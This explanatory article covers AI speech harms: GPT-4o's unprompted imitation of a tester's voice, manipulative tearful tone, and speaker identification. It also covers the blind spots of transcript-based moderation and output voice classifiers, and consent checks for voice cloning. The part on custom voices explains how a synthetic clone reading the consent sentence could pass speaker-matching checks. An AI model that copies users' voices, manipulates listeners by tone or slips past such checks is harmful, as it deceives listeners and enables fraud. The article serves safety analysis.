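# Harms specific to AI speech: unauthorised voice imitation, speaker identification and manipulative tone

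## What can go wrong in AI speech that a transcript does not show?

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers built most of their safety tools for text chatbots, whose output is only words. A spoken reply also has a voice, a pitch and a mood, and some harms come entirely from these. A model may start speaking in the user's voice, imitate a celebrity, sing a copyrighted melody, or use its tone to manipulate a listener's sympathy. A related worry is that a model processing sound may be able to name a stranger from a recording.

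How far any of this can happen depends on how the assistant works inside.

### Three designs

OpenAI has shipped three generations of ChatGPT Voice, and each is a good specimen of its type.

The original version was a cascaded system, which chained three separate models. A speech recogniser turned the user's recording into text, a large language model (the kind of program behind text chat) wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech program read it aloud. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on a newer speech model, points out that only text passes between the models in such a chain, so the speaker's emotion and speed cannot influence the language model. Nor can the other parts of prosody, such as pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses. A user who mutters "great, another delay" may get a cheerful answer, because the sarcasm was in the delivery and the recogniser passed on only the words. Arora, Chang and colleagues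 (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, still call the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. They list its drawbacks as errors that compound along the chain and the delay from running several models in series.

One safety advantage of the cascade is that an ordinary text-to-speech program later in the chain cannot copy the user's voice, because the audio goes no further than the recogniser.

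Advanced Voice Mode, the second generation, replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards, states that one neural network processes all inputs and outputs. The model could answer in as little as 232 milliseconds, and in 320 on average. The conversation still ran in turns. The system waited for the user to fall silent before the model replied, so a pause for thought or a burst of background noise could trigger a reply too early.

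GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares this to a telephone call and the older turn-taking to a walkie-talkie. Many times a second, the model selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a separate model (GPT-5.5 at launch) while continuing the conversation. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture in detail, but Moshi, a full-duplex model that the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, gives some idea of how such a model can work. Moshi represents the user's speech and its own as two parallel streams and extends them together.

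Full-duplex conversation has no natural gap for checking a finished reply, so OpenAI runs its checks on GPT-Live during the conversation, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

### How one stream carries words, voice and mood

A language model predicts the next item in a sequence of discrete codes. For text, those codes stand for word pieces. Sound is a continuous wave with no obvious places to cut it, so a speech-to-speech model of this kind needs a way to turn the wave into codes and back. Many models use a neural audio codec, a type of program engineers first developed to compress recordings.

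A codec has an encoder, which reduces each short slice of sound to a set of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sound from them. Between these steps, the codec replaces each slice's numbers with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned table of typical values. It keeps only that entry's position in the table, which is called an audio token.

One codebook gives only a rough copy of the sound, so codecs usually use several in sequence. As a greatly simplified example, suppose a slice of sound is represented by the number 7.3. The first codebook contains only multiples of five, so it encodes the slice as 5 and leaves 2.3. The second contains whole numbers and encodes 2 of that remainder. The third contains tenths and encodes the remaining 0.3. Three tokens now represent the slice, and each one after the first encodes what the earlier ones missed. Engineers call this residual vector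 quantization.

*Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) notes that Mimi, the codec inside Moshi, has eight codebooks and that its tokens cover slices of 80 milliseconds. Each second of speech therefore has 12.5 slices, or 100 tokens. A short, three-second sentence comes to about 300 audio tokens, compared with perhaps a dozen word pieces in text.

Much of that surplus is information about the speaker. A codec is meant to reproduce a recording faithfully, including the speaker's voice, so its tokens have to carry timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's even when both say the same word at the same pitch and volume. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes codec tokens as capturing all the fine detail of the signal, including the speaker's identity and the noise in the room.

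Developers can instead use phonetic tokens, which group together slices of audio that contain similar speech sounds. Arora and colleagues report that these tokens carry less information about who is speaking. Early speech models relied on them. But a model that answers aloud also needs a source for its voice, and many recent designs combine phonetic and codec information to improve the sound.

Research so far offers little hope that an engineer could isolate the codebook that holds a speaker's identity and remove it. In *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026) fed Mimi English speech in which they had altered the pitch, length and glide of the last syllable in small steps. The first codebook tracked the speech sounds, and the others correlated moderately with prosody. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) also found most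 linguistic content at the first level of the codecs it examined, but found some at every later level too. *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (2026) gives two accounts of where identity is held. Researchers generally assume that early codebooks hold coarse properties such as who is speaking, but some codecs are trained to put the words in the first codebook and leave timbre to the later ones. Neither account establishes where a particular trait is held. On present evidence, the tokens mix words, identity and emotion, so a model that learns to predict the tokens learns to predict all three.

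### Measuring whether two voices match

People recognise a familiar voice without being able to say how. Software recognises voices with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording. The network is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people.

The usual yardstick for "close" is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows, ignoring their length. The formula multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

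cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a toy embedding of three numbers, an assistant's assigned voice gives (2, 1, 2), a second clip of the same voice gives (1, 2, 2) and the user's voice gives (2, −2, 1). Each arrow has length 3, so the similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 9. The assigned voice and the second clip have a similarity of (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.89. The assigned voice and the user's voice have a similarity of (4 − 2 + 2)/9, or about 0.44. A program that accepts anything above 0.7 as the assigned voice would pass the second clip and flag the user's voice.

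Real embeddings are far longer. Two clips of the same person never match perfectly, because a cold, a cheap microphone or a raised voice changes the numbers. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to choose between more false alarms and more misses.

### One sentence, four deliveries

Consider a reply that no text filter would have reason to stop: "Please stay a little longer, I have something to tell you."

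A model may reply in the user's own voice, so that the user hears themselves say words they never said. Anyone who has only a recording could mistake the words for the user's. OpenAI saw GPT-4o imitate users' voices unprompted in rare instances during testing.

When an AI imitates a celebrity's voice without consent, listeners may trust the words because they think the celebrity is speaking. A listener who is asked to stay in the conversation, for example, may do so because they believe they know who is asking. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026), a study of safety filters for audio, lists the imitation of public figures among the risks specific to sound. It also includes cases where the voice and the words are harmful only in combination, such as sexual content in a child's voice.

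If an AI system sings a sentence to a copyrighted melody, the output may infringe the songwriter's rights even if the words are new. A transcript would not show this because it records only the words.

The last version is in an ordinary, permitted voice that catches and sounds close to tears. A listener who was about to end the conversation may now feel unable to, though there is no argument to weigh or false statement to correct. How strongly such a tone moves people is an empirical question, but OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because it thought such speech might be more evocative or harmful than the same content in text.

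All four would pass transcript moderation, the standard safeguard that OpenAI also applied to GPT-4o. A recogniser turns the speech into text, and a text filter scores the text. In Kang and colleagues' formulas, the transcript of a recording x is t = ASR(x), where ASR stands for automatic speech recognition, and the filter's score is a function of t alone. Two recordings with the same transcript must therefore get the same score, so even a better filter could not block the tearful version without also blocking the plain one. In practice the transcripts may differ a little, because a recogniser can mistranscribe a long sung vowel or write a sob down as "oh", but these errors are too unreliable to base a safeguard on.

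Kang and colleagues built AudioSafetyBench, a collection of more than 10,000 labelled clips in 17 languages, to show that the gap matters beyond one invented sentence. Among the harmful clips, they kept only those that off-the-shelf transcript moderation did not flag and that human reviewers still judged to be clear violations. The collection shows that such cases exist and that software can generate them in quantity. It cannot be used to estimate how common they are in real conversations, because the researchers excluded every harmful clip that transcript moderation caught.

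Letting a large model judge the audio itself did not work well either. On the speech clips, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it got both the voice-related risk and the content-related risk right. Google's Gemini 3 did this 36 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Audio 29 percent. These models often classified the words correctly but missed whose voice it was. The researchers' own system, AudioGuard, scored 83 percent. It runs a detector built on a speaker encoder on the sound wave and a text filter on the transcript.

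The size of that lead deserves some suspicion, because Kang and colleagues designed both the test and the winning system around the same list of risks. Their figures also appear inconsistent. On a set of clips made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, they report 89 percent for getting both sound and content right but 79 percent for sound alone, and the first number cannot exceed the second if both describe the same clips. The finding that general-purpose judges are weak at telling voices apart is more reliable.

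### When the harm begins with listening

Speaker identification, which means naming a person from the sound of their voice, differs from the four deliveries. The model recognises the person from the audio it receives, and the harm comes when it gives their name. A reply in the right voice and a neutral tone can still expose someone who expected to stay anonymous, and so could a written reply from a model that takes audio input.

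When a model addresses a caller by name, the transcript shows the name but not how the model got it. Repeating the name is harmless if the caller introduced herself a minute earlier. But if the model matched the timbre of her voice to a public figure's, it has identified her from her voice, and a text filter cannot distinguish this from ordinary politeness.

A model can also go wrong by ignoring information in the sound. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who asks a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. An adult should get an answer, but step-by-step instructions are unsafe for a child. The researchers wrote similar requests in English and Chinese, checked that each transcript was harmless by itself, and varied only the voice, the delivery or the background. Leading models usually identified the cue when asked about it directly ("Is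 the speaker a child or an adult?"), and they responded well when it appeared in writing. When the cue was only audible, they often ignored it in their answers, even with a standing reminder that the sound might matter. Most of the audio was synthetic, though the researchers repeated key results with human recordings.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It found that the speech models it tested contained acoustic information about the speaker but largely did not use it. A model may therefore contain the information needed to recognise a voice or a mood and still behave much like a cascade. This somewhat eases the concern about speaker identification, but not the concern about children. The reassurance may also be temporary, because the paper recommends training models to respond more to sound.

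### Dessa, a model with no text inside

Most speech-to-speech models still use text in some way. Moshi produces text tokens in time with its audio tokens, in effect a running script of its own speech. This lets it draw on what a text model has already learned. Arora and colleagues mention that such hybrids also let developers judge the content of a reply separately from the quality of the speech.

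On 23 October 2026, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey announced Dessa, a full-duplex speech model from his company Block. Block says it trained Dessa from scratch on human conversations, with no text and no pretrained model, and that the model has no transcription layer between its audio input and output (The Indian Express, 2026). Clubic's *Cette IA apprend à parler sans savoir lire* contrasts this with Moshi and Nvidia's PersonaPlex, which are both partly built on models trained on text.

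Researchers have built models that learn from speech alone since 2021, but *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) lists their grasp of meaning and their audio quality as unsolved problems. Block says that Dessa is, as far as it knows, the first model trained only on human speech that can hold a realistic live conversation with a person.

Anyone who wanted to moderate Dessa by transcript would have to run a separate speech recogniser on its output. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Block did something similar for its demonstrations, adding the subtitles afterwards. The missing script matters for ordinary dangerous content, such as spoken instructions for a crime, because developers have one less thing to inspect. It matters less for an imitated voice or a tearful plea, which Moshi's script would not show either. A more difficult problem may be that Dessa runs on a laptop, since checks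 on a company's own servers do not cover a model that works offline.

Outsiders know Dessa's abilities only from Block's demonstrations. The company has published about twenty recordings but no evaluation or model weights. In one clip, a person describes a surprise trip to Paris and Dessa responds in a tone that the team calls tearfully grateful. Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey’s new voice AI is taking over social feeds* reports that in another, Dessa asks a speaker who sounds distant to come closer to the microphone. It also calls one conversation partner Ronaldo for no apparent reason. Recordings picked by a company can show that a model produced such speech at least once, but not how often it does anything, including how often Dessa drifts into another person's voice. Block says it will give a small group of AI safety researchers early access.

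## Why would a model start speaking in the user's voice?

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in 2024, and OpenAI published a recording of it alongside the system card. In the recording, a red teamer, someone who probes a model for faults before release, is talking to the model. The model shouts "No!" and then, according to the caption, continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

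OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no rate. A service that holds 100 million spoken conversations a week would have 100,000 switches if they occurred in one conversation in a thousand, but 100 if they occurred in one in a million. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June, some with few or no safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that the weakness remained in the model after training. It relied on a separate program, an output voice classifier, to check the generated voice and end the conversation when a switch occurred.

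OpenAI has not explained what made GPT-4o speak in the user's voice. The account below is an inference from how such models produce sound, supported by one clue in the system card.

### Copying a voice from three seconds of sound

A speech-to-speech model that works with audio tokens produces its reply as a continuation of what came before. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token c, given all the earlier ones:

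p(c_t | c_0, c_1, …, c_{t−1})

The model predicts each new token from the earlier ones, which include the user's speech and its timbre. In GPT-4o, they also include a sample of the assigned voice, which OpenAI put in the system message, the hidden opening of the conversation, where a developer sets up the assistant. By the time the user finishes a first question, the sequence therefore contains two voices that the model could continue.

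Researchers had already shown that a model of this kind can continue speech in a voice that was not in its training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, a text-to-speech program that predicts codec tokens the way a language model predicts words. According to *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025), VALL-E needs only a three-second recording of a person to speak in that person's voice. "Zero-shot" in both titles means that the model needs no retraining for a new speaker.

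*VALL-E 2* (2024), a paper on its successor, sets out the procedure:

1. The program joins the transcript of the voice sample to the new sentence, making one longer text.
2. A codec turns the sample into tokens and places them at the start of the audio sequence.
3. The model predicts the tokens that should come next, given the joined text and the sample. One part of it predicts the first codebook in order, and another part fills in the remaining codebooks.
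4. The codec's decoder turns the new tokens into sound.

The model has a text and a recording of someone reading the first half aloud. No one specifies a voice, but the most likely continuation of the recording is the same person reading the second half. VALL-E also preserved the emotion and acoustic surroundings of the sample, so a recording of an upset person in an echoing room would tend to produce upset, echoing speech.

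A developer cannot simply remove a model's ability to copy a voice from a sample, because it also helps keep an assistant in its assigned voice. The sample in GPT-4o's system message sets the assistant's voice, much as a three-second recording sets the voice for VALL-E. Whether the model speaks in the user's voice depends on which voice in the sequence it continues.

### How a turn could go astray

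In a text chat, markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and the model learns that an assistant's reply follows a certain marker. Text models sometimes get this wrong and write the user's next message. A speech model that made the same mistake would say the user's next line aloud, and the voice it used would naturally be the user's own.

Real-time audio also involves more turns than text, and those turns are more often cut short or malformed, according to a footnote in OpenAI's system card. The company correlated some cases of imitation with short, often inaudible messages from the user. These tended to come from people in noisy places, such as drivers using the model hands-free, or from people who had just coughed.

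A little probability shows why a cough might matter. Let u be the probability, as far as the model's predictions go, that the user's turn is still running. If it is, the next sound should be in the user's voice. If the assistant's turn has begun, the next sound should be in the assigned voice. So, roughly:

P(next sound is in the user's voice) ≈ u

After a complete question, the probability that the model continues in the user's voice should be close to zero, because in recorded conversations the other person usually answers. After a cough or half a word, the same person often goes on talking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 1 in 100,000 after a finished question and 1 in 500 after a cough. A switch to the user's voice is then 200 times as likely after the cough, though still improbable.

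The error would also reinforce itself. A speech model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Once the first few tokens come out in the user's voice, they join the sequence and make it look even more like a user who is still talking. The value of u then climbs towards 1, and a brief slip can become a whole sentence. This account fits the caption of OpenAI's clip, which describes the model continuing a sentence rather than replying to one.

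However, a cough contains very little of the user's voice, so the model would have to get the timbre from the user's earlier turns. If this account is right, the model should switch voices more often once the user has spoken for several seconds, and more often after blank or broken turns than after clear ones. OpenAI's footnote supports the second prediction for "some instances" but gives no numbers. Nobody seems to have published a test of the first.

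### Was background noise an accidental command?

heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* reports a more dramatic explanation from the technology site Ars Technica, which suspected that background noise had acted like a prompt injection. A prompt injection is normally an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its developer's. On this theory, the noise accidentally had the effect of an instruction to drop the assigned voice and use the tester's, without anyone attacking GPT-4o. Ars Technica appears to have been the first to publish the idea, which remains conjecture.

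OpenAI's footnote partly supports the idea that noise causes the switch by resembling an instruction, since noise does seem to accompany some of the switches. But a noisy or empty turn could also cause a switch just by leaving the model with nothing to answer. That explanation assumes less, and it applies to coughs as well as traffic noise. The footnote also shows only a correlation, and it doesn't link the "No!" recording to noise in particular.

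heise reported at the time that OpenAI had given no reason for the imitation. The footnote appears in the web version of the system card and is missing from the same passage of the OpenAI PDF, so the company may have added it later.

### When the assigned voice wears away

Sudden imitation differs from speaker drift, in which the generated voice gradually becomes less like the assigned one. A drifting voice does not necessarily come to resemble the user's or anyone else's.

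Nvidia measured this in a full-duplex model it released in 2026. The model's speech decoder, the part that produces the sound, takes its voice from a three-second sample, much as VALL-E does. It then stays active for the whole conversation instead of starting afresh with each reply. Nvidia's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a test of the decoder by itself over four consecutive turns. A speaker-embedding program compared the output with the intended speaker, using cosine similarity:

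| Voice | Turn 1 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 0.757 | 0.685 |
| In the training data | 0.785 | 0.778 |

The score fell by 0.072 for the unfamiliar voices and by 0.007 for the familiar ones. Real recordings of the unfamiliar speakers scored 0.830 in the same test. Checks of clarity and sound quality alone would have missed the change. For the unfamiliar voices, the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong rose only from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, and a predicted score for overall sound quality fell only from 4.380 to 4.376.

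Nvidia attributes the drift to using a short sample of an unfamiliar voice, not to a general decline over long conversations. One possible reason is that the sample soon becomes a small part of the sequence the decoder is continuing. The decoder produces sound in 80-millisecond slices, so a three-second sample fills about 38 of them. A minute of the decoder's own output adds another 750 slices, leaving the sample as about 5 percent of the sequence. If the early output is slightly off, the later output continues the error. The model depends less on the sample when the voice is familiar, because it also learned that voice during training. This is one argument for training a model on a fixed set of preset voices.

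Nvidia reports similarity scores only for the first and fourth turns, so the similarity may keep falling after that or level out. The test used software rather than human listeners, and a drop of 0.072 does not directly show how different a voice sounds. The result is also not evidence of imitation, because the test had no user for the decoder to imitate.

### English answers in a Chinese speaker's voice

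A model's voice can also slip into one it learned in training. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, came across this while working out how to teach new voices to Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model from Alibaba. Its two main parts are the Thinker, which writes the text of the answer, and the Talker, which turns that text into audio tokens. The Talker also receives some of the Thinker's internal numbers, which depend on the question and on whether the user typed or spoke it.

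Chen trained the Talker to speak in two voices, one from a Mandarin speaker and one from an English speaker, using about 23 minutes of each person reading aloud. He used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. He then asked the complete model 20 questions in each language.

Typed questions caused no trouble in either language, and neither did spoken questions in Chinese. The answers had a similarity of 0.98 to the intended speaker. When the question was in spoken English, the English voice gave way. Its similarity to its own answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81, and the answers now had a similarity of 0.97 to the Mandarin speaker. (These figures come from a different embedding program than Nvidia's, so the two sets are not comparable. In Chen's later tests, real recordings of a speaker scored between 0.953 and 0.970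 against that speaker's average.)

The original model did not do this. When asked the same spoken questions, it kept one of its preset English voices almost perfectly, at 0.994. Chen concludes that the extra training caused the problem. With only one speaker per language, the Talker could predict the right voice from the language of the prompt, without relying much on the label that names the speaker. The language and the label always indicated the same person in the training data, but when they indicated different people in conversation, the Talker followed the language instead of the label.

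To check this, Chen retrained the model with different sets of speakers and repeated each run three times. The scores below show how close the English answers came to the intended speaker's real recordings.

| Speakers per language | Training | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reading aloud, plus spoken questions in the same language | 0.896 for typed questions, 0.885 for reading aloud | Drift spread to tasks that had worked before |
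| One woman, one man | Reading aloud | 0.864 (woman) | The woman's voice drifted, the man's held |
| One woman, one man | Reading aloud, plus spoken questions in the same language | 0.988 (woman) | The drift stopped |
| Two women, two men | Reading aloud, 200 training steps each | 0.804 (one of the women) | Both women's voices drifted, the men's held |
| Two women, two men | Reading aloud, 400 training steps each | 0.983 | No drift |

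When the model was trained only on reading aloud, with one speaker per language, its voice drifted in all three runs, and 59 of 60 answers to spoken English questions were closest in voice to the Mandarin speaker. Training for two or four times as long did not help, and at four times the speech became less accurate. Chen also tried adding spoken questions without making the question and answer languages match. The model's English speech then switched between the two voices, even when it was only reading aloud.

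Two remedies worked. The first was to train on the voices of at least two women and two men per language, each for the full number of steps. The second was to add spoken questions in the matching language, which was enough with one woman and one man per language. With a single speaker, adding these questions made the problem worse, as the first row of the table shows.

The experiment had at most eight speakers, and some of its details remain uncertain. The female voices all started from one preset voice and the male voices from another, so Chen cannot tell whether gender or the starting point determined which voices drifted. The embedding program could also barely distinguish the Mandarin speaker from the preset voice she had replaced, so the drifted answers may have been closer to the old preset than the figure of 0.97 implies.

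This result still helps explain imitation, although it contains no evidence that the Talker copied the person asking the question. Speaking the question instead of typing it changed which voice answered, so a user's audio can make a model switch from its assigned voice to one that isn't the user's. A check that looked only for the user's voice would have missed the change.

### Does constant listening make imitation more likely?

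A full-duplex model listens constantly, so it takes in more of the user's voice. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) examined how well the internal states of two such models, Moshi and SALM-Duplex, revealed the speaker's identity. The identifying information built up during the dialogue, and within a few turns both models fell into what the researchers class as the low-privacy zone. A model could draw on this information to imitate the user, but the study did not measure whether any of it reached the output.

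The researchers also tried disguising the user's voice as the audio streamed in. This restored privacy to a level they class as protected, although in one setup with Moshi the protection weakened over a long dialogue. The disguise might also guard against imitation, since a model cannot copy a voice it has not received, but the researchers tested it only for privacy.

Other features of full-duplex design may lower the risk. If the explanation based on lost turns is correct, a model starts speaking in the user's voice when it continues the user's turn as its own. Moshi puts the two speakers in parallel streams, so their turns don't run together in a single sequence. The separation is incomplete, because the model still uses both streams to predict its own next sound.

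In Nvidia's model, the part that listens to the user passes on only text and a few control signals, such as when to start and stop. According to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*, the speech decoder works from these and from the model's three-second voice sample. The user's timbre therefore has no obvious way to reach the decoder. This gives the model the main safety advantage of a cascaded system, but probably also makes it less responsive to the user's tone, as cascaded systems are.

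The risk depends more on whether information about the user's voice can reach the part of the model that produces sound than on whether the conversation is full-duplex. In GPT-4o, one network handled everything. In Qwen3-Omni, the Talker receives internal numbers shaped by the user's speech. Outsiders know too little about GPT-Live's design to say whether such information can reach the part that produces sound.

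There appear to be no published figures for how often any open speech-to-speech model switches into its user's voice, though measurements would be better evidence than arguments from design. Anyone with the computing power could collect them, since Moshi, Qwen3-Omni and Nvidia's model are available to download. A researcher would run many conversations, including some with coughs and broken turns, and use speaker embeddings to check whether each reply was closer to the assigned voice or to the user's.

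The main difficulty is that rare events need very large tests. If a model completes n independent conversations without switching to the user's voice, the true rate of switching could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand conversations without a switch would leave open a rate of about 3 in 1,000, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

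## How do preset voices restrict what a model can sound like?

A model that can copy a voice from a few seconds of sound could, in principle, speak in almost any voice, but ChatGPT offers its users nine. OpenAI narrows the range in several steps, each of which blocks a different way the model could produce an unwanted voice. It described these steps most fully for GPT-4o in 2024.

### From the recording studio to the menu

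OpenAI made its preset voices with voice actors, so the assistant has the voice of someone who agreed to the job. But the actor's consent doesn't stop a network trained on many speakers from producing other voices.

The voice sample in the system message gives the model an approved voice to continue, but does nothing to rule out the user's.

Post-training goes further. In this stage a developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and sound of many kinds, and teaches it how an assistant should behave. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on ideal answers, all spoken in the voice of the sample. It has not published the exact method, but in the usual form of such training the model receives the voice sample v and the user's speech u, and a program computes a penalty from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the ideal answer, c_1, c_2 and so on:

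penalty = −Σ log p(c_t | v, u, c_1, …, c_{t−1})

Training adjusts the model's weights to shrink this number. The user's voice changes from example to example while the answer's voice always matches the sample, so the model learns to take its voice from v and only the content from u. OpenAI also post-trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of user voices so that it would behave the same way for everyone. That variety probably helps the model learn this separation too, as a wider range of speakers did in Chen's experiments with Qwen3-Omni.

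The formula also suggests why some risk remains. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the penalty, but one it gave 0.999 adds only 0.001. Once the model nearly always picks the right voice, the examples do very little to correct its rare slips into another voice. The model also learns little from them about situations they don't contain. If few of OpenAI's examples had a user's turn that was just a cough, the model had little chance to learn what to do after one.

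As a last layer of restriction, ChatGPT's users choose a voice from a list and cannot upload a recording for the assistant to copy. OpenAI used such an upload, a clip of a chosen speaker, as its example of how voice generation could help fraudsters. Developers who build on GPT-Live can send the name of a listed voice, such as "marin", and must start a new session to change it.

A menu of preset voices doesn't limit what users can play into the microphone. Someone could play ChatGPT a recording of a politician and ask it to continue in that voice. Only the model's training or a check on its output could then prevent the imitation. OpenAI used an output voice classifier to catch imitations that got past its other safeguards.

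A list of preset voices restricts timbre much more than delivery. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's text-to-speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts starts from several presets but lets developers change the accent, pitch and tone with a written prompt. An assistant in an approved voice might therefore still do an impression of someone, as a comedian does, by borrowing their accent, rhythm and catchphrases.

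### What OpenAI reports about GPT-Live

GPT-Live also uses predefined voices in ChatGPT. OpenAI remastered the nine existing voices for the launch in July 2026. It said the model has safeguards against imitating a real person's voice, but did not say what they are.

The only published evidence is a remark in the system card. Red teamers from inside and outside OpenAI tested the model with its system-level protections switched off, first without any safety training and then in two further rounds. The company used the early findings to choose areas to concentrate on, such as sexual content and self-harm. It wrote that voice cloning and impersonation were already "policy-compliant by default".

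If so, OpenAI has made progress since 2024, when it admitted that unintended imitation was still a weakness of GPT-4o and relied on a classifier to end the conversation when this happened. GPT-Live apparently behaved well without the classifier.

The two statements may not cover the same thing. "Voice cloning and impersonations" seems to describe requests that testers made, such as copying a clip or pretending to be an actor. But GPT-4o had imitated people who hadn't asked it to. A model could refuse every request for an impersonation and still start imitating the user's voice after a cough. OpenAI doesn't define "policy-compliant" or give the number of conversations, and its test tables have no row for imitation.

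OpenAI has not explained the improvement either. Dedicated safety training cannot account for good behaviour that preceded it, but the ordinary training that gives GPT-Live its voices might. A design that keeps the user's audio away from the part of the model that produces sound could also account for this behaviour.

### Custom voices and proof of consent

Other large developers also use preset lists. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* advertises 30 voices in 24 languages, and Amazon's speech-to-speech model, Nova Sonic, has a set of named voices. But companies that put these models into their own products often want a voice that customers will recognise as theirs. Several developers therefore sell custom voices, so these companies don't have to choose from the preset list.

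OpenAI offers two ways to make one. The first copies a recording, and OpenAI limits it to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team. Its guide sets out the procedure:

1. The speaker reads out a fixed sentence in one of 16 languages, declaring that the voice is theirs and that OpenAI may build a synthetic version of it. Any departure from the script makes the request fail.
2. The customer uploads a second recording, of at most 60 seconds, for the model to copy.
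3. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, runs a similar check, which it describes in xAI's *Custom Voices*. One program transcribes a passphrase while the speaker reads it. Another computes speaker embeddings for the passphrase and for the longer recording, and compares them. xAI claims that as a result "you can't clone someone else's voice", but it gives no error rates.

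According to that announcement, every custom voice has to pass both checks. But xAI's *Custom Voices* documentation, last updated on 15 October 2026, describes how enterprise customers can create voices directly from their own software with a request that requires only an audio file. xAI doesn't explain the difference. Those customers may complete the checks elsewhere, but the documentation doesn't mention a passphrase.

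Microsoft asks for a more specific consent statement, in which speakers give their first and last names and name the company that will use the voice. This makes it harder to reuse consent given for one company for another. Google restricts access to its own cloning feature, which customers have to request.

OpenAI's and xAI's checks establish that the same voice produced both recordings, but not necessarily that a living person spoke. A fraudster who already had a clone from another program could make it read the consent sentence, then submit more of its speech as the sample, and the two recordings would match. To catch this, the company would have to detect that the speech was synthetic. Publishing the sentence in advance makes the fraud easier because the fraudster has time to prepare the recording. Limiting cloning to approved customers probably protects against this better than the consent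 sentence does, since a fraudster would first have to get through a sales process.

OpenAI's second route lets any customer of its API, through which developers use its models, describe a voice in words, including its accent, pitch, texture and apparent age. OpenAI then generates the voice for use with GPT-Live, without requiring a recording or consent. An organisation can keep up to 100 of these voices.

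The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, public figure or fictional character. OpenAI warns that the voices may not be unique, since other customers may generate similar ones. A description could also produce a voice close to a real person's without naming anyone, whether or not the customer intended it. The guide does not mention comparing the result with the voices of well-known people.

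Developers who use the API therefore no longer have to work from a fixed list. OpenAI relies partly on their honesty. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) states that developers must not use the models to deceive and must make clear to people that they are talking to an AI. It also describes classifiers that can halt a conversation. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also put SynthID, a watermark, into supported GPT-Live audio. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* describes the same watermark as imperceptible and states that all of that model's speech carries it. A watermark may help an investigator trace a recording later, but a person who answers the phone cannot hear it.

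### Services that take the customer's word

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, says that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how Consumer Reports tested voice-cloning services. The researchers chose free or cheap services with different safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as a scammer might. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo made no technical check of consent. They only required the researchers to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to say they had the right to use the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific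 phrase first, but Consumer Reports found ways around those protections too, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*.

The Consumer Reports test showed that an ordinary customer could clone a stranger's voice with widely available products and no special skill. It covered only six services, chosen for their variety, so "four of six" is not an estimate for the whole industry.

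Some of the people Consumer Reports heard from believed they had already encountered AI voice imitation. Brookman quotes a member in New York who got a call from a "grandson" asking for $5,000 after a car accident. A bank teller said it was a scam, but the member didn't believe her because the caller sounded just like the grandson. Such accounts cannot establish that the caller used AI, since frightened relatives can also mistake a human impostor for someone they love.

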